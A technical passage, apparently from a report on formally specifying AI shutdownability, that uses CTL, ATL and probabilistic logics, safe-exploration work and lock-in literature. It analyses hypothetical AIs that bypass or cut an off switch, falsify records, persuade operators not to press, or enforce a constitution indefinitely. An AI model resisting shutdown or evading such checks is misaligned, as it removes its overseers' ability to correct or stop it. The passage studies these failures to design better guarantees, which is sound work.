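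A final state can contain a record of how it came about, so one could try to replace a preference about the past with a preference about that record. This works only if nobody can falsify the record, because an agent that can falsify it has a reason to do so.

Byrnes's distinction explains what goes wrong in Turner's example, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of the switch. His "other preferences" include preferences about paths and about what is possible, and preferences about paths aren't enough by themselves. Soares and colleagues scored complete three-step histories and still ran into their dilemma. The two rooms show that even a score for a complete infinite path can't be right in every environment, because judging whether the humans remain in control requires knowing what they could have done.

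### Ways around the result

A designer could include the missing fact in the state. If each room has a label that reads "exit" or "no exit", staying in room A produces different paths in A-open and B-open, and a fixed penalty for "no exit" works in both. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares environments with the same states. But the label has to be correct, so someone has to work out what is reachable and update the label when the building changes. A sensor that reports whether a switch is connected wouldn't be enough, because a connected switch is no use if the human can't get to it. The agent may also be able to tamper with the label, as with the logbook.

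Another option is to use a constraint instead of a reward. With a penalty, an agent will still give up the switch if doing so brings enough reward. If work in C gave 10 points a step instead of 1, a penalty of 5 would leave 5, and the agent would gain by cutting the switch. With a constraint, no amount of reward can make up for losing the switch. Skalse and Abate prove that "maximize this reward, provided that another reaches a threshold" has no equivalent single reward, except in degenerate cases. They also cite a proof by Shuwa Miura that constraints can express strictly more tasks than rewards can, if a task consists of a set of good policies and a set of bad ones.

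Constraints in reinforcement learning, though, usually limit the expected total of some cost, which is itself a fixed function of states and actions. "Enter A and stay" therefore has the same cost in both environments. Such a constraint prevents the agent from exceeding the limit in exchange for more reward, but it does not distinguish between the two environments. To solve both problems, the constraint itself has to be a branching property, such as AG EF off, that is checked against the actual transition system.

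A designer could also recalculate the reward for each environment. Skalse and Abate consider this unsatisfactory because someone would have to list by hand every state from which the start is reachable. That overstates the labor, since the backward search described earlier produces this list automatically for a finite system. Their more serious objection is that the calculation requires τ, whereas much of the appeal of reinforcement learning is that an agent can learn in an environment nobody has mapped. If the map is wrong, the reward will be wrong too, possibly without anyone noticing.

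The agent could instead learn what is possible as it acts. Attainable utility preservation, covered in a later section, uses a reward that depends on what the agent could achieve in its environment. Skalse and Abate sketch a more general algorithm but did not implement it. While learning its main task, the agent also learns to estimate how well it could do at a side task, in this case returning to the start. The algorithm multiplies the main reward by a factor that is 0 if the agent can't return and approaches 1 as its prospects of returning improve. The agent can learn this estimate without following a policy of returning to the start.

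The sketch requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so it would have to get locked in a room to learn that the room locks. That is harmless in a simulator that someone can restart, but not where the loss is permanent. The formula also fails when the main reward is negative, because multiplying that reward by 0 removes the penalty and makes the agent prefer the locked room.

Skalse and Abate say their scheme arguably excludes the instruction never to enter a state where the agent couldn't receive a feedback signal, because that instruction makes sense only when there is more than one agent. This is a further gap for shutdown, since the side tasks measure what the agent itself could do, whereas whether a human can still press a switch depends on what the human can do.

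## Who can bring shutdown about, how surely and how soon

AG EF off has the same gap as these side tasks. The path to shutdown it requires can consist of anyone's moves, so the formula holds with "bypass" even though the AI could stay in B forever. The path can also be arbitrarily improbable or long.

### What the human can force

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, distinguish closed systems, whose behavior depends only on their own state, from open systems, which also respond to an environment that makes its own choices. CTL suits closed systems because it treats all moves alike. For open systems they introduced alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, which replaces CTL's A and E with an operator ⟨⟨T⟩⟩, where T is a team of players. ⟨⟨T⟩⟩F p is true in a state if the team has a strategy that eventually makes p true, whatever the other players do.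 A strategy is a rule that gives a player's move after every possible history.

The CTL letters E and A are the extreme cases, corresponding to the team of all players and the empty team. EF off therefore means that all the players together, including the AI, could bring shutdown about. Alur and colleagues call this "collaborative possibility", in contrast to "adversarial possibility". Their example is a multiprocessor computer called Gigamax, whose designers wanted no processor to be permanently blocked from a memory cell. Engineers had checked a CTL formula meaning that each processor can always still read and write if all the others cooperate, whereas the ATL version guarantees access even if they don't.

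For shutdown, the adversarial formula is AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off, which means the human can always force shutdown. The table shows where the inner part, ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off, is true.

| State | Basic | With "bypass" | With "cut" |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | yes | no | no |
| H | yes | yes | yes |
| S | yes | yes | yes |
| B | – | no | – |
| C | – | – | no |

In the basic version, the AI has to continue from W to H, where the human can press, so AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off holds at every state. With "bypass", the formula holds only at S. At H the human can force shutdown by pressing at once, but if she waits, the AI can go to B and stay there. A designer could fix this by giving the human a move of her own from B to S, such as cutting the power.

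A computer can check the formula with a small change to the backward search described earlier:

1. Put every "off" state into the set Z.
2. Add a state where the human moves if at least one of her moves leads into Z.
3. Add a state where the AI moves only if all of its moves lead into Z.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. Z then holds the states from which the human can force shutdown.

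With "bypass", the search adds H because of "press" and then stops. W stays out because one of its moves leads to B, and B stays out because neither of its moves leads into Z. Alur and colleagues show that checking ATL takes time proportional to the size of the system times the length of the formula, as it does for CTL.

The stronger formula also solves a problem from the section on logic, where AG EF off could hold on the whole tree but fail once the AI adopted a policy. In *Reasoning about Choice*, van der Hoek, Troquard and Wooldridge treat this kind of loss as an effect any agent's choice can have. One of their examples is an office worker who can retire after any day's work, but can also commit himself never to retire.

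In a finite system where the players take turns, AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off holds exactly when AG EF off holds under every policy the AI could adopt. If the human can force shutdown from every reachable state, no AI policy can close off every path to shutdown. The converse uses the fact, cited by Alur and colleagues, that in a turn-based game either the human can force shutdown or the AI can prevent it. If the AI can prevent it from some reachable state, then one of its policies allows the system to reach that state and prevents shutdown from then on, so AG EF off fails under that policy. A designer who has verified AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off can therefore retrain the AI without checking it again, as long as the moves in the model stay the same.

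A weaker requirement might accept "bypass" on the assumption that the AI won't stay in B forever. Alur and colleagues define two kinds of fairness assumption that a game can impose on a player. Under weak fairness, the player must eventually make any move that stays continuously available. The AI then has to leave B, but it can alternate between W and B forever, since "continue" is available only at every other step. Under strong fairness, the player must eventually make any move that keeps becoming available, so the AI eventually continues to H and the human can press. In their similar example, a train keeps asking to enter a crossing and a controller keeps refusing. A fairness assumption is reasonable for a railway controller whose program someone has read, but for an AI that might resist shutdown, it takes for granted that the AI will eventually cooperate, which is the point in question.

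### Knowing which button works

So far we have assumed that every player sees the whole state. Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, show what goes wrong without this assumption. In their example, a robber wants to open a bank safe but doesn't know the code, and a wrong code locks him in the vault. In plain ATL he counts as able to open the safe, because he has a rule that always works, "if the code is 00000, type 00000; if it is 00001, type 00001", and so on. But he can't follow this rule, because the vault looks the same to him whatever the code is.

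The same can happen to the person at the switch. Suppose the human at H has two buttons and can't tell which one works. Pressing the wrong one permanently disables the switch. Under plain ATL, she can still force shutdown, because "press the working button" is a winning strategy.

The usual repair is to admit only *uniform* strategies, which prescribe the same move in any two situations that look the same to the player. This isn't enough by itself. "Press left" is uniform, and if the left button happens to be live, it works. The human even knows that one of the two uniform strategies will succeed, but not which. Philosophers call this knowing *de dicto* that a strategy exists, as opposed to knowing one *de re*. The difference lies in the order of two phrases:

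- *De dicto*: for every state she considers possible, some strategy works.
- *De re*: some strategy works for every state she considers possible.

To shut the system down, the human needs a strategy they know will work. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (Tabatabaei and Jamroga, 2023) builds this into the meaning of ⟨⟨T⟩⟩, which requires the team to have one executable strategy that succeeds from every state that any member considers possible. Under this definition, AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off is correctly false for the two-button panel, because the human cannot tell which button is live, and it becomes true if the live button is labelled.

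The human doesn't have to work out the strategy herself. Jamroga and Ågotnes mention a company that hires consultants to devise a plan that its own staff can carry out. An operator with a correct emergency manual is in the same position as the staff. Shutdown is harder when two operators have to act together. If they can talk first, they can pool what they know. If they can't, both have to find the same working plan, know that the other has found it, know that the other knows this, and so on.

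Whether the human can be sure of shutdown also depends on her memory. Suppose a wrong press does no harm and the same button stays live. If she remembers her last attempt, she can press left, then right, and is sure to succeed. Without memory, she has to do the same thing each time, because H always looks the same, and she may press the dead button forever. Alur and colleagues add that a player must be able to observe the goal, since otherwise it makes little sense to ask whether she can reach it. For example, an operator who can't tell whether an AI is off or only silent doesn't know when to stop trying.

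All this makes the property more expensive to check:

| What the players see and remember | Cost of checking ATL |
|---|---|
| Everything | proportional to system size times formula length |
| Part of the state, no memory | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Part of the state, full memory, one player per team | EXPTIME-complete |
| Part of the state, full memory, teams of several | undecidable |

Jamroga and Dix proved the result for players without memory in *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed ∆P2-complete*. Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a program could solve in polynomial time if it got instant answers to NP questions, and every known method for the hardest of them takes exponential time in the worst case. Alur and colleagues proved the result for single players with memory. The checker must track which states the human considers possible at each point, and even five states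 have 31 combinations.

"Undecidable" means that no program gives the right answer for every system. Alur and colleagues announced in 2002 that the problem is undecidable for teams, citing a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis, and many others repeated the claim before anyone published a proof. Dima and Ţiplea published one in 2011, in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. They turn any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a game in which a team of two plays against a third player. Each teammate is unable to tell certain neighboring histories apart, and so must make the same move in both. To avoid an error state, the teammates must choose moves that together simulate the machine's computation step by step. They can avoid errors forever exactly when the machine never halts, and no program can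 decide for every machine whether it halts.

One can still check a particular control room with two operators. But *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023) reports that real systems are hard to verify in practice, as the theory suggests. It proposes checking each agent separately against a simplified description of the others, which replaces one undecidable problem with several exponential ones. For an off switch, it seems better to avoid the problem by giving a single operator a clearly marked button that works in every state.

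Strategies in ATL are also deterministic. Suppose the AI secretly picks which of two buttons is live in each round, and pressing the wrong one is harmless. The formula ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off is then false, because whatever fixed plan the human follows, the AI might happen to choose the other button every time. But if she chooses by tossing a coin and the AI can't predict the toss, she has an even chance in each round and a chance of over 99.9 percent of shutting the AI down within ten rounds, so in practice she can shut it down.

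### How surely

A button that works once in a million presses satisfies EF off, because some path leads to shutdown. ATL doesn't account for the button's reliability either. If we model chance as a player on the human's side, she counts as able to force shutdown with this button. If we model chance as an opponent, she can't force shutdown even with a button that works 99 times in 100, because it could fail every time.

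Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson devised probabilistic CTL, or PCTL, to reason about reliability and deadlines. It replaces A and E with an operator that has a probability threshold. P≥0.99 [F off] is true in a state if the paths from there that reach "off" have a total probability of at least 0.99. In a finite system, each "off" state has the value 1, and each state with no path to "off" has the value 0. The value of any other state is the average of the values of its possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. A computer can find these values by solving a set of linear equations. Where the human has a choice, the calculation can use the move with the highest value to find the highest probability of reaching "off" that she can achieve.

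The table compares three buttons in the basic version of the switch example. The human can press the button whenever she is at the switch, and a failed press returns the system to W unless the button jams.

| Button | AG EF off | Best chance of shutdown eventually | Best chance within ten presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works 99 times in 100 | yes | 1 | almost 1 |
| Works once in a million | yes | 1 | 0.00001 |
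| Works 999 times in 1,000, otherwise jams for good | no | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The second button satisfies AG EF off even though it is useless, and the third fails it even though most people would be glad to have it. The third fails because the formula rules out every possibility of permanent failure, however remote, and no physical switch can meet that standard. A more realistic requirement is that, over a stated period, the system has a probability of at most 0.001 of entering a state where the human can't shut it down. The period matters because small risks add up. A switch that has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking in each round and is never repaired has about a 0.999 chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, but it is certain to break eventually.

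A probability threshold alone doesn't exclude the second button either. If the human can keep pressing it, the probability that it eventually works is exactly 1. To exclude it, the specification also has to limit the number of attempts or the time.

### Choice is not chance

A model that contains probabilities can also assign one to the human's choice, as an ordinary MDP does. Suppose that each time the human is at the switch, she presses it with probability 0.001. The probability that the AI survives 1,000 rounds is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. It falls to 0.0045 percent for 10,000 rounds, and the probability that the AI survives forever is 0.

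The exact figure doesn't matter. A Markov chain is a transition system in which chance decides every move, and this is what remains of an MDP once the AI's policy is fixed. In a finite Markov chain, if "off" is reachable from every state, the chain reaches it with probability 1:

1. Let the chain have *n* states. From each state, some path reaches "off" in fewer than *n* steps.
2. Each of these paths has a positive probability. Since there are finitely many, one of them has the smallest, which we can call ε.
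3. In any *n* steps, then, the chance of missing "off" is at most 1 − ε.
4. The chance of missing it *k* times in a row is at most (1 − ε)^k, which approaches 0 as *k* grows.

The reverse is also true, since a chain can't be certain to reach a state that it has no path to. So in a finite Markov chain, "shutdown always remains reachable" and "from every reachable state, shutdown happens with probability 1" hold in exactly the same cases, and AG EF off no longer distinguishes shutdown that remains possible from shutdown that is certain to happen. If the contented human has any positive probability of pressing the switch, she is certain to shut the AI down eventually, and if that probability is 0, the chain is the same as for someone who has no switch.

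The fairness assumption in the section on logic had the same effect. The result depends on the chain being finite. A human might trust the AI more each day, so that her chance of pressing the switch on day *n* is 1/(n + 1)², which gives 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16. She might press it on any day, but the AI has a probability of exactly one half of running forever. This model has infinitely many states because each day needs its own state. Shutdown is always possible in this model but isn't certain, and the uncertainty comes only from a forecast of her trust, which has nothing to do with whether the switch works.

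It is better to leave the human's move as a free choice and use probabilities only for chance events, such as whether a button works. In the basic version of the switch example, with a reliable button, the probability of shutdown then ranges from 0 if she always waits to 1 if she presses. This range fairly describes her control, because she can turn the AI off or leave it on. If the press instead has a fixed probability of 0.001, the range shrinks to the single number 1.

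Adding the AI's choices makes the model a game with two players and chance. Probabilistic versions of ATL have formulas for such games. For example, ⟨⟨human⟩⟩P≥0.99 [F off] means that the human has a strategy that leads to shutdown with probability at least 0.99 whatever the AI does. Her strategy may involve tossing coins, so the formula now gives the right verdict for the panel whose live button changes secretly. The formula requires only that she be able to press, so it can be true even if she never will, including when the AI has talked her out of it. A later section discusses this problem.

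### How soon

A guarantee that the human can eventually force shutdown sets no limit on the delay. Suppose the AI returns control to the human only once a day and each step takes a second. The human can always force shutdown eventually, but she may have to wait 86,400 steps for her turn, and an AI that has gone wrong could do a lot of damage in that time.

An observer also can't catch a violation of a requirement that something happen "eventually". *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a monitor for the requirement that a reactor will cool down sometime. The monitor can confirm the requirement once the reactor has cooled, but until then it has to leave the answer open, since the reactor might still cool later. Similarly, if an AI keeps promising to return to its switch, the monitor can't establish that it has broken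 the promise, because it might still return. With a deadline of *k* steps, the monitor has an answer after *k* steps at the latest.

The time-bounded operator F≤k means "now or within the next *k* steps". The backward search can check the formula ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F≤k off if it runs for *k* rounds and each round uses only states from earlier rounds. In the basic version of the switch example, the first round adds H and the second adds W, so the human can always force shutdown within two steps, but not always within one.

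In a finite system without chance, every round except the last adds at least one state. So if the system has *n* states and the human can force shutdown at all, she can do it within *n* − 1 steps. A guarantee of eventual shutdown therefore implies a deadline, but one that is usually too late to be useful. For the system of thirty on/off components mentioned earlier, that deadline could be over thirty years away at one step per second.

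Together, the three repairs give AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩P≥0.99 [F≤k off]. This requires that at every point the human has a strategy that shuts the AI down within *k* steps, with probability at least 0.99, whatever the AI does. The button that works 99 times in 100 meets this requirement with *k* = 2, since from W the human needs one step to reach the switch and one to press it. The one-in-a-million button would need about 4.6 million presses to reach the same probability, which would take almost nine years at one press a minute.

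The deadline and the threshold are engineering and risk decisions that can't be derived from logic alone. "Off whenever pressed" needs its own deadline, because an AI that finishes its current project before obeying might take years to shut down.

### Being able to get home

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) was an early attempt to use a requirement of this kind in machine learning. It dealt with robots that have to explore in order to learn. Most exploration methods assumed that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by some policy, and so can eventually recover from every mistake. This assumption is false for most physical systems, such as a helicopter, which can't take off again after it crashes.

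They don't require that the agent can always return, because some very unlikely series of events could break almost any machine. They use a safety level δ between 0 and 1 instead. The agent has a home state and a belief about its environment, in the form of probabilities for different transition functions. Whether an outbound policy is safe depends on the following procedure:

1. Draw a transition function at random according to the agent's belief.
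2. Follow the outbound policy from home until a recall at time *T*.
3. Switch to a return policy.

The outbound policy is *δ-safe* if some single return policy gets the agent home with probability at least δ. The helicopter can then land safely with probability at least δ when its owner decides to end the experiment.

Moldovan and Abbeel reject three simpler definitions. One forbids certain states or actions as unsafe. This fails because the same action in the same state can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one, much as moving from P to Q in the previous section was acceptable unless the AI also moved from Q to P. Another requires only that each possible environment contain some way back. In their counterexample, the agent is certain that a way back exists but doesn't know which of two routes it is. This is the robber's problem again, and they solve it the same way, by requiring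 one return policy that works across the possible environments.

The last alternative averages the possible environments into one. For example, a door might be either permanently open or permanently locked, with equal probability. In the average environment, each attempt succeeds half the time, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get through eventually. In reality, its chance is one half however often it tries. Treating the human's decision as a coin toss was a similar mistake, because it modelled a decision that might never change as a new random draw each time.

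Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by building an environment in which the agent has a chance of getting home if and only if a given logical formula has a solution. They therefore replace the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently. This condition uses the average environment but subtracts a penalty for each move whose outcome is uncertain. If a move either always works or never works, and the agent assigns probability *p* to it working, the penalty is 2*p*(1 − *p*).

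Suppose a door on the agent's way home is open with probability 0.9. In the average environment, the agent always gets through eventually, after about 1.11 attempts on average, and each attempt carries a penalty of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The estimated chance of getting home is therefore 1 − 1.11 × 0.18, or 0.8. The true chance is 0.9, so the method overestimates the risk of failure by a factor of two. The agent first computes the best return policy with these penalties. It then looks for the outbound policy that explores most while keeping the estimated chance of return at or above δ. Any policy that meets this condition is δ-safe, but the method also rejects some safe policies.

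In the first experiments, the agent explored grids of squares with heights from 1 to 5. It could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it could see the heights of neighboring squares. With standard exploration methods, it often dropped into places it couldn't leave. With the safety constraint, it covered a larger share of randomly generated grids.

The second experiment simulated a rover on real terrain data for an area of Mars measuring two kilometers by one. A signal from Earth takes so long to arrive that the rover has to plan its own way. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. Moldovan and Abbeel ran it for 15,000 steps at each safety level and measured how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell:

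| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover without a constraint learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A constraint of 0.98 based on the plain average environment did as badly, which suggests that the penalty for uncertainty matters in practice. At δ = 1, safe exploration was impossible. These results come from a single area and measure how much the rover learned, so they don't show how often a rover at δ = 0.70 would end up stranded.

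In the previous section, Skalse and Abate's agent could learn that a room locks only by getting locked in it. The rover avoids this by measuring slopes from a distance and updating its belief before it moves. Moldovan and Abbeel consider it critical for safety that an agent can learn about a move without making it. Relying on this ability also limits the method, which can protect the agent only from dangers that its belief already includes.

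The random recall time is a possible weakness in the definition. In the Mars experiment, a recall comes after about 1,000 steps on average, so a policy that is certain to strand the rover after 5,000 steps still has a 99.3 percent chance of a recall in time, and passes at δ = 0.98. The algorithm replans after every step, so it would keep postponing the move that strands the rover, but the definition alone permits the policy. AG EF off would rule it out, because it applies to every reachable state, however late the system gets there.

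Moldovan and Abbeel also mention a stricter version, in which the agent must be able to return within a fixed number of steps with probability δ. If "home" is replaced with "off", this version covers how surely and how soon the agent can be shut down. But the agent controls the return policy, so a helicopter still counts as safe if it could land when its owner recalls it but keeps flying instead.

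## Lock-in as the permanent loss of alternatives

The formulas so far protect one destination, such as "home" or "off", but a system can reach that destination after it has destroyed something else. For example, a helicopter that always obeys a recall may still spray the wrong field before it lands. Lock-in is the more general problem of permanently losing any alternative people may want to protect, which could include an elected government, a language or an old forest as well as an off switch.

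### Closed sets of states

Let the label p mark the states in which a given alternative is realized. Some states may have no path to p. From such a state, the system can only move to other states with no path to p, because if the next state had one, this state would too. These states therefore form a *closed set*, which the system cannot leave once it enters. Lock-in with respect to p means entering this set, which cannot happen if AG EF p holds. To protect several alternatives, a designer requires AG EF p for each. The backward search described earlier can check this by running once per alternative.

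A locked-in society can still change. A closed set can contain many states, so the society could go through booms, crashes and changes of government forever without returning to p.

Suppose the AI in the basic version of the switch example manages land with an old forest on it. At W it has an extra move, "clear", which leads to W′. From there everything works as before, with states H′ and S′, except that the forest is gone.

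| States | EF off | AG EF off | EF forest | AG EF forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, H | yes | yes | yes | no |
| S | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| W′, H′, S′ | yes | yes | no | no |

Shutdown remains reachable from every state, and the human can force it within three steps, so the stronger formula AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off also holds. But if the AI clears the forest before she presses the button, the forest is still gone after the AI shuts down.

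### Choosing what to protect

To protect every alternative, a designer would have to keep every reachable state reachable, so the system would need a way back from every move. The basic version fails this requirement because no path leads out of S. Pressing the switch is therefore lock-in with respect to "the AI works", unless someone adds a "restart" move from S to W. More generally, if p is permanent and excludes q, no system can satisfy both AG EF p and AG EF q, because reaching p makes q unreachable.

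The problem gets worse as states are described in more detail. If a state includes a record of the past, every action makes some states permanently unreachable. For example, once an AI has sent an email, it can't reach any state in which it never sent that email.

Some commitments are also desirable. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a report from the research group Forethought, suggests that people might want to enshrine basic human rights for a very long time, or permanently prevent the use of weapons that could collapse civilization. It adds that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values later. People may therefore have to rule out some alternatives to keep others open.

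So someone has to choose what goes on the list, because it can't be derived from logic alone. Even the wording of an item matters. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, notes that people who have cleared a primary forest may be able to grow a secondary forest that looks much the same but has a different ecology. Clearing is then lock-in with respect to "the old forest stands", but not "a forest stands here".

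For alternatives that people may want to give up, a designer could use a milder rule that requires p to stay reachable until the humans decide to abandon it. Under this rule, an AI may clear the forest only with permission. The rule protects people only if they decide freely and know what they are giving up.

### A permanent guarantee of shutdown

AG EF off also closes an alternative. Let q mark the states in which an AI is running and no path leads to shutdown. If AG EF off holds, none of these states is reachable. Suppose people can choose whether to install a guarantee, which nobody can remove, that shutdown will always remain possible. Installing it takes them into a closed set of states from which q is unreachable, so by the definition above it is lock-in with respect to q.

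That is usually the purpose of the guarantee, but people might later decide that some AI systems have a right not to be switched off, or they might want a life-support controller that nobody can turn off. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists the rights of AI systems among the questions we may not yet be wise enough to settle. It recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after, say, twenty years unless people reauthorize them. Thomas Jefferson proposed a similar limit of 19 years to James Madison. The countries that created the satellite network Intelsat began with interim agreements and started to negotiate definitive ones five years later. The temporary terms helped bring in countries other than the United States.

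A guarantee of shutdown could also have an expiry date, but then AG EF off might fail from the first day, because the formula also covers the states after the expiry. People can't have both a permanent guarantee and the freedom to abandon it. Expiry dates don't entirely avoid the problem either, because a rule that every law must expire is itself permanent if nobody can repeal it.

### What an open option is worth

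The formula AG EF p requires that p always remain reachable, whatever could be gained by giving it up. Economists instead ask how much keeping an option is worth. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and, separately, Claude Henry showed that standard cost-benefit analysis undervalues preservation when a loss is irreversible and people may learn more by waiting. The value it leaves out is called the *quasi-option value*.

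*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) gives a two-period example that can be applied to the forest. Clearing the forest costs 1 unit. Compared with leaving it alone, clearing is equally likely to bring a benefit of 4 units or nothing, and people learn which before the second period. Waiting a period multiplies all costs and benefits by 0.9.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never clear | 0 |
| Clear now | −1 + ½ × 4 = 1 |
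| Wait, then clear without using the new information | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Wait, then clear only if the land is worth 4 | ½ × 0.9 × (4 − 1) = 1.35 |

Waiting for the information is the better choice, worth 1.35, but an analyst who compares only "clear now" with "never clear" will recommend clearing. The quasi-option value is the value of learning given that people wait, which is 1.35 − 0.9 = 0.45. Financial economists use a different "option value", associated with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, which measures the net gain from waiting given that people will learn. Here it is 1.35 − 1 = 0.35.

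If the discount factor were below ⅔ instead of 0.9, waiting would be worth less than 1, and people should clear the forest at once, even though they would regret it half the time. Clearing it would still violate AG EF forest.

The quasi-option value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and learning together. If people could restore the forest for free, or if waiting taught them nothing, it would be zero. It doesn't depend on risk aversion, since the table uses only expected values. Delay can also cause irreversible losses. In the OECD's example of global warming, acting early commits money irrecoverably, but waiting allows irreversible warming.

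There is little evidence on the size of the quasi-option value. The OECD reports that Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that this value justified conserving more tropical forest in Costa Rica, but mattered considerably less than conventional questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

An off switch has quasi-option value if its operators expect to learn something about the AI and would act on what they learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies option-value economics to companies adopting AI, cautions that an option must be a credible right, with a meaningful later decision about whether to use it. If a hospital comes to depend on an AI so heavily that nobody would dare turn it off, the switch has little option value even though shutdown is still reachable.

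*Metis AI* (Li, 2026) argues that systems that maximize expected value will systematically undervalue open options, because they treat a decision as a one-shot calculation. That is true of an analyst who compares only "now" with "never", but the 1.35 in the table is also an expected value. An agent that plans ahead with accurate beliefs will include it automatically. However, the agent values options only as means to its own goals. If it is certain that it should keep running, nothing it could learn would make it want to be off, so the switch has no quasi-option value for it.

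### Menus and future tastes

Keeping options open can also make sense for people who know all the facts but not what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers someone who chooses a menu now and one item from it later. Suppose her ranking of menus is complete and consistent, the number of items is finite, and two conditions hold:

- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it.
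- If adding some items to a menu makes no difference, adding them to a larger menu that contains it makes no difference either.

Kreps proved that she then ranks menus as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. Her ranking agrees with the formula

V(A) = Σₛ max U(x, s),

where A is the menu, s runs over her possible future tastes, and the maximum is over the items x in A. In words, she finds the best item on the menu for each taste and adds up the scores.

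Any ranking of this form meets the two conditions. Adding items to a menu can't make its best item worse. And if the added items make no difference, they don't beat the existing best item for any taste, so they won't beat the best item on a larger menu either. The harder part of the theorem is the converse, that every ranking that meets the conditions has this form.

Suppose the human at the switch may later be content with her AI or worried about it:

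| Item | Score if content | Score if worried |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 3 | 0 |
| Pause | 2 | 1 |
| Shut down | 0 | 2 |

The menu {run} is worth 3 and {shut down} is worth 2, while a menu with both options is worth 3 + 2 = 5. Adding "pause" to the menu with both leaves its value at 5, because "pause" is never the best choice there. But adding "pause" to {run} alone raises its value from 3 to 4.

Each state of a transition system also has a menu of the listed alternatives that are still reachable from it. Along any path this menu can shrink but never grow, so its value by Kreps's formula never rises. Requiring AG EF p for every item means that no item may ever be lost. Kreps's formula is more lenient, since losing "pause" doesn't lower the menu's value while the other two alternatives remain. But if the switch later breaks, the human will wish "pause" were still available. Later sections cover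 penalties for lost options and POWER, which averages over goals much as Kreps's formula sums over tastes.

Using the formula still requires a judgement about which future tastes count and how much, and Kreps's theorem can't separate how likely a taste is from how strong it is. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) obtains uniqueness results that were impossible in Kreps's model by enriching the set of choices. It also allows for people who sometimes prefer commitment, such as a smoker who would rather have no cigarettes in the house, whom Kreps's first condition rules out.

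### What writers on AI mean by lock-in

Many writers use "lock-in" more loosely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies it to choices that become difficult to reverse, and discusses the railway gauge that replaced more than twenty incompatible ones in the United States after the Civil War. Engineers could still re-lay the track, so the country isn't locked in under the formal definition. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on the environmental risks of AI, is closer to that definition. It calls lock-in a stricter form of path dependency in which a past choice "effectively renders alternative future choices inaccessible". The formal definition can cover choices that are only "effectively" inaccessible if the model leaves out moves that nobody could afford.

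*The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that AI models' own traits and preferences will become harder to change as the models become more capable, and that beyond some threshold, reversing a preference by further training will take increasing effort. This too describes reversal as difficult rather than impossible, but it bears directly on corrigibility.

The formal definition fits the most dramatic scenario in the literature well. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how a dominant power could fix a constitution indefinitely. The power would build an AI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, put it in charge of the police and army, and store copies in many places. As later versions learned and changed, the power could reload the original to check that they were still faithful. If the AI succeeded, no path would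 lead to a different constitution. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that such an institution could last for millions of years and plausibly trillions.

But MacAskill objects to defining lock-in as a state that society can't escape. In some of the cases that worry him most, powerful people could change course but never do. If a dictator could call free elections but never does, a path to them still exists, so AG EF elections may hold throughout his rule.

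The logic of strategic ability handles part of this objection. If only the dictator can call elections, the citizens can't force them, and the formula AG ⟨⟨citizens⟩⟩F elections is false. But MacAskill also expects that the subjects of such a ruler may be beings designed to support him. They might be able to overthrow him easily but never want to. Finnveden and colleagues reject definitions based on ability because it is hard to say what options a being has if someone created it to dislike using them.

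Finnveden and colleagues instead define lock-in by prediction. A feature of the future is locked in at some time if an observer would have had notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. This observer is extremely well informed and has seen the histories of millions of similar civilizations. The definition covers the dictator with loyal subjects, but also the contented human at her switch. Once she is sure to leave the AI running, its future is predictable and therefore locked in, even though she could switch it off at any moment. Finnveden and colleagues concede a similar drawback, that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash, irrevocable decision from one made by a thoughtful society that is unlikely to change its mind but remains open to doing so. That distinction is essential for corrigibility, so a definition based on what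 people can do is still necessary.

Lock-in can also happen without any single irreversible step. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. Suppose its chance of losing power is 10 percent in the first period and halves in each later one. The government could fall in any period, so AG EF "a new government" holds, yet the chance that it never falls is about 81 percent.

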